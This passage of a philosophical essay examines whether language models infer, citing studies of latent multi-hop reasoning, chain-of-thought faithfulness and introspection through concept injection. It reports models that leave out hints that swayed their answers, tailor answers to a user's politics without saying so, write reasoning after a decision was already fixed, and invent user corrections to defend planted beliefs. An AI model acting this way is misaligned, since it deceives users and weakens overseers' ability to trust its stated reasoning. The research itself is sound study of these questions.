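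A correct answer is weak evidence of an intermediate step, because the model may have seen the question's subject and its answer together in training. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could say "the United States" because so many texts connect her with that country, without working out the year, 1984. To exclude such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They counted how often models that could answer both parts of a question could also answer the whole without writing out any steps. The best models succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country,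 but only about 5 per cent when it was a year.

A model can reach correct answers to similar questions in different ways. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used a technique that translates the numbers in a middle layer into the words they most resemble. They looked only at correct answers. When a small version of Llama 3 had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite nearly always appeared along the way. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. For example, the model could answer 1942 for *Cape Fear* with no detectable trace of its director, Martin Scorsese.

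Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly correlated with the model's accuracy on a task, and more strongly with how the model represented the task. If adding one fixed list of numbers to the representation of each question would bring it close to the right answer, the model tended to go directly to that answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods can decode only some of what a network represents, so the model may have represented Scorsese in a form they could not read.

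*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in longer chains of facts, items from late in the chain were often easier to read from the model's state at the last word of the question than earlier items, even in the first few layers. A model may therefore partly represent a conclusion before it clearly represents the premises, and the order in which items become readable is a poor guide to what the model derived from what.

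Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on invented facts to find out why a network may have both facts needed for a two-step question and still not combine them. The network learned every fact individually, but its two-step training questions used only some of them. After enough training, it could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in those training questions, but it never did better than chance if it had learned the second fact only on its own.

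Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where in the network each step happens. On a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. On a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate item, and the upper layers then have to use the second fact, though they have only learned to pass on its answer. When the researchers rebuilt the network so that information went through the same layers twice, it could combine the unpractised facts as well.

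In a variation on the swap, they replaced the network's representation of the intermediate item with a representation of the *same* item taken from a different fact. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, as if the network had a separate representation of the item for each fact it appeared in. Later in training the answer usually stayed correct, and the network became able to answer new two-step questions at about the same time.

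Open models combine facts given in the prompt much more reliably than facts stored in their weights. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested such models without letting them write out any reasoning. In one condition, the prompt stated the necessary facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen similar chains of facts as decoys. The three models it reports in most detail, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two facts correctly every time and three facts at least 94 per cent of the time. When they had to rely on memory, they combined two facts in only 37 to 64 per cent of cases, and four or more in at most 12 per cent, although they could answer a question about each fact separately.

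Putting the facts in the prompt did not always help. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the same three models could almost always name a point directly connected to a given one, but they could name a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The second task is harder because the point must not also be directly connected to the given one, but the result suggests that these models have no general ability to combine two facts in one pass.

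### Dependence, rules, taking and articulation

All the accounts of inference that give causation a role require the conclusion to depend on the premises. Even within one model, some answers meet this requirement and others don't. Llama's translations probably do, because the model seems to reach them through the English opposite, but its answers about directors' birth years may not. An answer that depends on an intermediate state can also inherit that state's errors. If a model's intermediate state wrongly represented Dallas as being in Oklahoma, we would expect the model to answer "Oklahoma City", and the mistake would be in the premise, not in the step from premise to answer. Siegel treats this kind of inheritance as the mark of inference, though she is writing about the justification of a person's beliefs.

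The next criterion is that a rule built into the architecture leads from premises to conclusion, as in what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call bare inferential transitions. Engineers use "architecture" for a network's fixed design, as opposed to its learned weights, but that usage doesn't exclude rules in the weights from meeting the criterion. A system can have a built-in rule and still follow it in only a small percentage of cases if memory limits or boundaries within the system interfere, so the failures on long chains are compatible with such a rule. The failures of Zhang's network, where the second fact was in the wrong layers, may also be compatible with one.

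The rule must also be about how thoughts are structured, not about their subject matter, and the Dallas example seems not to meet this requirement. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, someone who moves from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" makes an inference only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured. By this standard, the model would need to represent both Texas and the fact that its capital is Austin. But that fact seems to lie in the connections between the features, so the step resembles the built-in routine that leads from "it rained" to "the streets are wet".

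Invented names are a better case. Suppose a prompt states that Tam founded Brell and that Tam's father is Oske, then asks who the father of Brell's founder is. Training cannot have produced a routine specific to these names, so whatever leads the model to answer "Oske" must also work for other names, as a rule about structure would.

For this to be a bare inferential transition, the model's states must also have separate parts, as sentences do. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language, without changing the other two. But the meaning of a sentence also depends on the order of its parts. "Tam is Oske's father" and "Oske is Tam's father" have the same parts, and these swaps do not show how a model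 distinguishes such thoughts.

Boghossian's Taking Condition is harder to apply. The features that Lindsey and colleagues describe in the Dallas example represent things like a city, a state and the naming of a capital, not one fact's support for another. Their method captures only a small part of what happens in the model, so it might have missed such a feature. A built-in rule would already give the model what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call implicit taking. Explicit taking would also require a disposition to endorse the step. A language model will readily endorse one, but it has learned from countless human explanations and may endorse a good argument whether or not it used it, as the model did when it endorsed carrying the 1 in addition.

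No step within a single pass would count as inference if inference had to be conscious and put into words, with the thinker noting her premises as premises. The model produces no words until the pass is over, and nobody has established that any of its states are conscious. Models can write out steps before they answer, but whether those steps produce the answer is a separate question. Many ordinary human inferences also fail this requirement for inference.

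### Whether a network has beliefs to infer from

The most basic objection is that a network has no premises to infer from. Premises are things a thinker believes or supposes. On this view, a language model contains only numbers that help it predict words, so it has learned that "Austin" is likely to come next but hasn't learned that Austin is the capital of Texas.

Someone who thinks networks infer can reply that a brain, described at a similar level, contains only cells that make other cells fire. If some of this activity amounts to believing that Dallas is in Texas, that must be because of what it does. The Texas features do some of the same things, since the word "Dallas" activates them and the network's answer about the capital varies with them. One might object that "Texas" by itself is neither true nor false and so cannot be a premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open a similar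 question, whether going from the thought "brown cow" to the thought "cow" is an inference.

A stronger version of the objection is that someone who believes Dallas is in Texas can use that belief whenever it matters, not only for one question. Models do this unreliably. Detkov and colleagues mention that a model may learn who has been elected president and already know whom that person married, yet be unable to name the president's spouse. In Wright's view, a creature must mostly follow the basic rules of inference to have beliefs at all. A model that can state two facts but combines them only about half the time is a doubtful case. But people also fail to combine things they know. A man may know that his train leaves at six and that the clocks went forward last night, and still miss it, so the difference between him and the model may be one of degree.

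The defender might also give up the claim about belief. People can infer things from a supposition without believing it, as Wright's detective does. A model need not believe that Tam or Brell exists to work out who the father of Brell's founder is. It only has to treat the statements in the prompt as true when answering, which it seems to do when it follows the right chain and ignores the decoys. A critic will say that only someone with beliefs can suppose anything. Even so, the case for networks is stronger here than with remembered facts, because the models use information in the prompt far more consistently.

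Others object that inference is something a *person* does. Ludwig and Munroe say that there is nobody inside the visual system to draw a conclusion, and they could say the same of a network. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether a thinker or only some part of her follows the rules built into her mind. They suggest that she may be following them even when she cannot help it, as when somebody mentions polar bears and she thinks of them. But this presupposes that there is a thinker, and these critics deny that there is one in a network.

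In Boghossian's version of the objection, nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning. Smithies's example of the toddler partly answers this, since nobody holds her responsible for her inferences either. The example shows that a reasoner need not be responsible for her inferences, but not that an inference can occur without a reasoner. The swap test cannot settle whether there is a reasoner. Even if a researcher replaced Texas with every other state in turn and got the right capital each time, the critic could still say that nobody had drawn a conclusion.

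## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what produced its answer

Many language models write out steps before they answer. Suppose a model is told that 30 per cent of a population own at least one television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four, and is asked what share of the population owns at least four. It might write, "24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent, so the answer is 7.2 per cent." It has put its premises into words and marked the conclusion as following from them. Nobody knows whether it did this consciously, but it otherwise seems to meet the strict requirement that a thinker note her premises as premises. No step within a single pass could meet that requirement.

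An explanation given afterwards cannot have helped produce what it explains. The model that claimed to have carried the 1 had already added 36 and 59, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that wrote a poem and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. Written reasoning, by contrast, comes before the answer, and the model receives it as input when computing each later word, so the steps could produce the answer. But they may not, just as Lehrer's lawyer had his argument in front of him though it was not what convinced him.

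### Planting an influence

One way to test written reasoning is to add something to the prompt that should influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team biased the prompts, for example by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. The test is similar in design to the stockings experiment.

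*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

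Young ran a larger version on 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option.
3. If it switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. This happened 10,276 times.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint and did not merely mention it.

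By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. For a second measure, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table compares the two measures for the five hints that consisted of added text.

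| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

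The figures for the professor suggest that models nearly always mention him but often do not present their answer as based on his opinion. A model might write that a professor favours C, set this aside, and then find its own arguments for C. The honesty of that account depends on whether those arguments would have led the model to C without the professor's opinion.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard and that the model may have changed. The percentages are therefore poor measures of how often a model discloses what influenced its answers in general. Some of the switches in answer may also have had nothing to do with the hint, so there would have been no influence to report.

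Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models evidence of what the user would like to hear, a cue closer to what models meet in ordinary use. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns the user's politics either from a short summary or from raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information appears in the user's message or in the result of a search the model has apparently run. For answers that took the user's side, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

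All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to work out the preference from raw material, and less often when it came from a search rather than a message. The gap between messages and searches ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The 11 models checked could usually tell which side the material favoured, so they had not simply failed to understand it. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state the decision more often. Only about half of the answers took the user's side, so some may have done so by chance. But chance does not easily explain the gap between messages and searches, because the wording was identical in both.

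### What an omission leaves open

Reasoning that omits an influence is incomplete, but the steps it contains may still have helped produce the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites a reply to the planted-influence tests. The reply's title includes the claim that chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization".

An example makes the reply plausible. A nurse mentions to a doctor that the previous patient had Lyme disease. This prompts the doctor to order a Lyme test, which comes back positive. If she says her diagnosis rests on the test, she gives the right basis for it, even though she leaves out the nurse's remark, without which she would not have reached it. A hint might likewise lead a model to consider option C first, and the model might then choose C on the basis of its written steps.

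The reply is less reassuring about Young's experiment, where every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Steps that lead to a wrong answer normally contain a mistake, and the model had not reached that answer without the hint. The hint may have caused the mistake, which then led to the answer. In that case the stated premises did produce the conclusion, but the unstated hint led the model to use those premises. Or the hint may have produced the answer directly, and the written steps played no part in producing it.

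A researcher cannot distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the steps mention the hint, but she could give the steps to a copy of the model that had never seen the hint. If the copy also chose C, the steps would be enough to lead to that answer without the hint. She could then change the steps in the first model's reasoning while leaving the hint in place. If that model still chose C, its original answer probably did not depend on the steps.

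### Editing and cutting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of this second kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected a model's written reasoning on eight sets of questions, typically about four sentences per answer. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately, to see how often its answer matched the original.

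Having the full written reasoning instead of none changed the model's answers to algebra problems more than 60 per cent of the time, but changed its answers on three sets of school science questions less than 10 per cent of the time. The model already got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right without writing anything, so reasoning could improve few of those answers.

In another test, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the television problem, they changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent, though the figure in the question was still 24. The model then calculated that 20 per cent of 30 per cent is 6 per cent. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67 per cent. As in the swap of Texas for California, the model drew the conclusion that the altered premise supported.

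Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning might help for some reason other than its content. Writing gives a model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, but this did not improve accuracy. To check whether the wording contained a code that human readers would miss, they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. In the model they tested, at least, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the steps.

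A model can rely on its written reasoning and still reason badly, as a person can. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning changed the model's answers more than on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 per cent.

A model also relies less on its written steps when it can do more without them. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the written steps mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

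Detkov and colleagues found that models that have to answer immediately can rarely combine long chains of remembered facts. Writing down an intermediate result makes it available to the model's next pass. If a task needs more steps than a single pass can perform, the written steps have to carry some of the computation, unless the model is using the text as a code for something other than what it appears to say. The written steps may still omit an influence on how the model approached the task.

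An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that asking for an early answer tests whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any causal influence. Turri's butcher would still judge that the meat weighs 25 pounds if we covered the scale, but he may have been relying on the scale until then. Asking a model for only the answer may also make it process the question differently. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

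### Four ways steps can be related to an answer

The two kinds of test together suggest four descriptions of written steps:

- The steps are *necessary* if the model would not have given the answer without them.
- They are *sufficient* if they would lead the model to the answer without any hint or other push.
- They are *redundant* if the model would have given the same answer without them.
- They were *composed after the answer was fixed* if the model had already settled on the answer and then wrote steps to suit it.

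A step cannot be both necessary and redundant, but the other descriptions can overlap. The lawyer's argument was sufficient to establish his client's innocence, redundant because the cards had already convinced him, and composed after he had made up his mind. A redundant step can still be honest, as when a clerk adds up a column a second time.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each reasoning step is necessary, one step at a time, in 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, steps were necessary 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, steps were necessary less than 18 per cent of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. However, one of the tasks is judging whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, which a capable model can probably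 do just by reading it.

The paper also counts it in a model's favour if no single step is sufficient for the answer. This is a questionable mark of good reasoning, because sometimes one step should be sufficient. The line "24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent" ought to be enough for anyone to choose the right option, and the conclusion should follow from exactly that premise.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the final answer inside two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, before the models had finished writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could read the answer from the internal state long before another model could predict it from the text. Stopping the models at that point cut the writing by up to 80 per cent with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, stopping early cut it by up to 30 per cent, and Boppana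 and colleagues describe the reasoning there as genuine.

They also found that when a model wrote that it had made a mistake or suddenly understood something, its internal state almost always shifted considerably during that response. So even a model that often writes more than it needs to does not seem to make such remarks merely for effect.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can compose reasoning steps after the decision has been made. The researchers studied models deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, and could often predict the decision from a model's internal state before it had written a word. That alone would not show that the reasoning played no part in the decision. We can predict that a competent adult will say 95 before she starts to add 36 and 59, but she still has to add them to get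 the answer. But when the researchers altered the internal state to favour the opposite decision, the models changed their behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and their written reasoning often justified the new decision.

In these cases, the decision seems to have caused the premises, whereas in an inference the premises cause the conclusion. But the range of 7 to 79 per cent suggests that the early state was sometimes only a leaning that later reasoning could reverse. Choosing whether to use a tool is also more like making a plan than drawing a conclusion from evidence.

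### Defending a planted belief

A hint in a prompt leaves some doubt about what it did inside the model. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, put a false belief directly into a model's internal state, without changing the text of the prompt. The belief was about what the user had asked for. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ou asked a model for a haiku about, say, a quark, and recorded its internal state just before it began to write.
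2. Ou removed the part of the recording that was not specific to quarks.
3. While the model was processing a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added the rest of the recording to its internal state.
4. The model then wrote its reasoning and its haiku without further interference.

Ou did this with eight topics and six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models named the planted topic in 47 of the 48 model-topic combinations. Four of the models finished their haikus cleanly enough for Ou to score them, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the planted topic. Their reasoning began with that topic and never mentioned the real one.

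Warnings hardly helped. When the prompt also restated the real topic, only 3 per cent of the haikus were about that topic alone, and another 5 per cent covered both. In some of their reasoning, the models tried to explain the conflict. One model, asked for a haiku about a quark while Ou planted "antibiotic", reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark but had "then corrected themselves and said antibiotics", though nobody had mentioned antibiotics. In the model Ou examined most closely, 29 per cent of the reasoning written after a warning contained an invented action by the user. The share rose from 8 per cent after a vague warning to 46 per cent after one that named the real topic.

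Ou compares this with choice blindness. Participants in that experiment were holding a misleading photograph, whereas the model had the correct request in its prompt. In a control test, Ou put the false topic into the prompt as a written request, then added the warning naming the other topic. The model followed the warning in six of eight cases. The planted belief therefore resisted a correction that usually overrode a written request.

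Because we know what caused the belief here, we can see which parts of the reasoning are false. The model reasons that the user wants a haiku about antibiotics, so it should write one. This may accurately describe how it came to write the haiku, since planting a different topic produces a haiku about that topic instead. But the model is mistaken about where the premise came from, as a shopper who cited the sheerness of the stockings may have been. The imaginary correction cannot have led the model to its belief about the request, because Ou had planted that belief before the model wrote anything. One passage can thus contain both a premise that led to the answer and an equally sincere-sounding one that the model made up later.

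"Belief" may be too strong a word. Perhaps Ou made the model misread the prompt, and it then accurately reported what it had misread. Ou disagrees, partly because models usually misreported the topic even when Ou interfered only with a neutral instruction that came after both the request and the warning. Either way, the user made no such correction. A more important limitation is that the figures for invented corrections come from one small model. Ou and an automated judge agreed on 21 of the 24 passages they both classified, but an invented correction is sometimes hard to tell from a clumsy reading of the warning.

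### Whether a model can stand behind its reasons

Leite holds that a person makes something her reason partly by committing herself to it. One might think a model does the same when it writes "D, because 24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent". We would then have to ask how the model behaves afterwards.

One test is to refute the model's stated reason and see whether it withdraws its answer or looks for better support. Because language models often shift towards whatever a user suggests, the test should use two equally insistent objections, only one of which damages the reason. The model should give way only to the one that does, since a model that gives in to every objection is not committed to anything. It should also apply its reason to other cases. If it advises a bank to refuse a loan because the applicant's income is irregular, it should raise the same concern about the next applicant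 with an irregular income. And it should not produce a new reason for the same answer every time the last one fails.

Some of the experiments already provide this kind of evidence. When Ou planted an instruction to reply with a sonnet and then asked the model whether the user had requested this, it insisted that the user had. It wrote a haiku only after a correction that stated the real request, and even then it assumed the user had changed their mind. The model seemed committed to a request that the user had never made. Leite also requires that endorsing a reason help explain what the person believes, and the invented history could not explain a belief that came before it.

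The model with the altered television figures is nearly the opposite case. Its answer did depend on its stated premise, but someone else had written the number in that premise into its reasoning, and the model carried on from it. Anyone who took responsibility for the premise would have noticed that the question gave the figure as 24 per cent, not 20.

It is also unclear whether a model should be answerable for its reasoning or only for its answer. When people think aloud, they try out ideas that they later drop, so we usually hold them to what they finally assert. Young's word search found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their answer to the user only about 28.6 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answers. If a model is answerable only for its answer, the justification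 it is held to often omits an influence that its reasoning mentions. A user who sees only the answer could refute every reason in it without changing the hint's effect.

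## Whether language models can detect the internal causes of their answers

When neither a model's answer nor its written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, a user can still ask the model directly. When asked, the model that had added 36 and 59 described a method it had not used. But one false explanation doesn't prove that models have no access to their own workings. Researchers can test for such access by putting a known state into a model and asking the model about it.

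### What makes a self-report introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy:* the description is true.
- *Grounding:* the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
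- *Internality:* this influence runs inside the model, and not through words the model has already written and can read.
- *Metacognitive representation:* the model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it, so the report is more than the state coming out as a word.

An accurate report does not show that a model detected the cause of its answer, because the report can be true by luck or by training. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned to say so, and it would say the same thing if it had a different design but was trained on the same text. Similarly, suppose a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and says that it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. If it would also say this after recalling "Austin" directly from "Dallas", its explanation is no evidence of which happened, even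 when it is true.

The third criterion is more controversial. Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. With the temperature set low, the model described its recent responses as consistent and unadventurous, and concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped the responses that led to the conclusion. Lindsey would not, because anyone who read the same responses could have drawn the same conclusion. Carruthers would see less of a contrast with human introspection, since he thinks people also learn their own thoughts by interpreting cues.

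Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate the neurons that drive a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". Its report is true, grounded and internal, but the model had not recognised anything about itself before it said the word. If researchers instead asked whether it noticed an unexpected thought, a correct "yes" would be harder to explain this way, because an impulse to say "love" would not itself make the model say "yes". Lindsey admits that answers to this kind of question provide only indirect evidence that a model represents its own state.

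### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main method is concept injection. To plant the thought of dust, for example, a researcher takes these steps:

1. She records the model's internal activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracts its average activity after the same request about other words. The remaining pattern represents dust.
2. She tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
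3. On some trials, she adds the pattern to the activity in one layer while the model reads the question and replies. On others she adds nothing.
4. She counts a success only if the model says it detects a thought before it mentions dust, and then identifies it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. With injections in later layers, it sometimes detected the thought only after writing the word, which fails the test of internality. In successful trials, it often added that the thought felt intense or intrusive, but Lindsey had no way to check such details.

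An injection might simply push a model towards saying "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained all the apparent success of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, at detecting injections. But the same model was up to 88 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten sentences had received an injection, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A bias towards "yes" would not help it choose between sentences. The model lost this ability when the researchers injected the patterns in later layers.

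A model may also deny detecting something that it can detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Before it was trained as an assistant, however, the same model claimed to detect injections about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one. Training apparently made the model's reports informative, but also made it less likely to report the injections it could detect.

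### Whether the model meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the difference between drawing a conclusion and merely being caused to have one. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asks in the next turn whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models usually say, correctly, that it was an accident.

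She then repeats the conversation but injects the pattern for bread while the model reads the sentence, before "bread" appears in its reply. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. It sometimes made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, much as people explained choosing photographs they had not chosen. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model took back its claim.

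Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, Lindsey also injected the pattern for a different word, which reduced denials less than the pattern for the matching word did. Injecting the matching pattern after the reply, while the model read the question about its intention, did not reduce denials. Injection reduced denials most at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

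The model seems to have judged whether it meant the word by using its earlier internal state, in which it was, or appeared to be, about to say "bread". If it had only reread the sentence and worked out what it would have said, it would have reached the same verdict with and without the injection, because the sentence was the same in both cases.

But the verdict was wrong, because the word came from the researcher and not from the injected pattern. The model apparently detected that its earlier state matched the word and used the match as evidence that it had intended the word. Suppose a man is about to shout "Stop!" when a hidden loudspeaker plays a recording of his voice shouting it. He may well think he shouted, since he remembers intending to. His belief depends on his having had the intention, but not on whether the intention had any effect.

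Matching is normally a good guide because a model usually says what it was about to say. It would mislead Lehrer's lawyer, whose argument matches his conclusion perfectly but was not what convinced him. The experiment therefore gives evidence that a model's report about its own word can be based on an earlier state, but it also shows that such a report can fail to track whether that state produced the word.

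### Detecting a change or detecting something odd

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) examined how models come to report an injection. The researchers gave three open models a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or nowhere. The model had to name the position or answer "none". The researchers looked only at the first word of its reply, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue.

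They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the small units that make up each layer's attention component. In each model they identified 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 per cent of all its heads. They switched these heads off by replacing their outputs with those the heads would have produced without an injection. They switched the heads on in an untouched run by substituting outputs from a run with an injection. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

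| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Answered "none" despite an injection | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, with gate heads switched off | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Named a position with no injection | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| The same, with gate heads switched on | 42% | 69% | 63% |

One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position the model names. Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position about 40 per cent of the time and the gate heads' position at most 5 per cent of the time. When the gate heads were switched off, the models mostly answered "none" even when the router heads carried the location. A network can therefore contain information about where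 a change occurred and still answer that there was none.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success in such tasks shows a model monitoring its internal states. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my state" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only that its state was unusual would answer just as well. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported injections on these trials too, even after being told to distinguish the effects of the prompt from injections.

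Zou and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the models don't react to just any disturbance. When they replaced the concepts with random patterns of the same size, the models found the right position less than 7 per cent of the time and reported a change no more often than in untouched runs. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that the models located best and had not selected the random patterns. Patterns of the same size may also differ greatly in how much they disrupt later layers.

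Zou and colleagues add that noticing an anomaly inside oneself is already a kind of access to one's internal states. That seems right, but it is the wrong kind for detecting inference, because a merely caused conclusion need not feel or look odd. When the thought of rain brings wet streets to mind by habit, everything is working as usual, so there is no anomaly to notice.

Under less favourable conditions, models may fail to report a change. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gave eight open models ordinary test questions, altered one part of the computation, and asked whether anything had changed. He then measured how well their reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones. The score was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, where 0.5 means no distinction and 1 means a perfect one.

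The models nevertheless contained information about the alterations. In two of them, a simple classifier reading the internal activity distinguished altered runs from untouched ones 96 and 75 per cent of the time. One model always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but reported lower confidence in it after an alteration. When Ferrara trained a model to report alterations, it correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 untouched runs in a test with patterns that were not in its training. Ferrara's models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and he did not restrict the test to concepts they had already been shown to report. His result therefore does not contradict the successes of other models, but it suggests that success depends heavily on the conditions.

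### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Nisbett and Wilson held that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues applied a similar standard to language models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that others lack.

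A model could have this advantage without observing anything about its own reasons. When asked how it would answer a question, it might answer the question internally and report the result. Similarly, a woman can work out how she would answer a question about the capital of Texas by answering it in her head. She learns that she would say "Austin", but not whether she would recall the answer or infer it.

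Song and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. They found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them. A model should therefore predict itself best, because it resembles itself most, and they found no further advantage from being the same model. A woman's identical twin might likewise guess her answers better than a stranger would, without having any access to her mind. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better, because the model predicting and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but agrees that this does not show awareness of their own processing.

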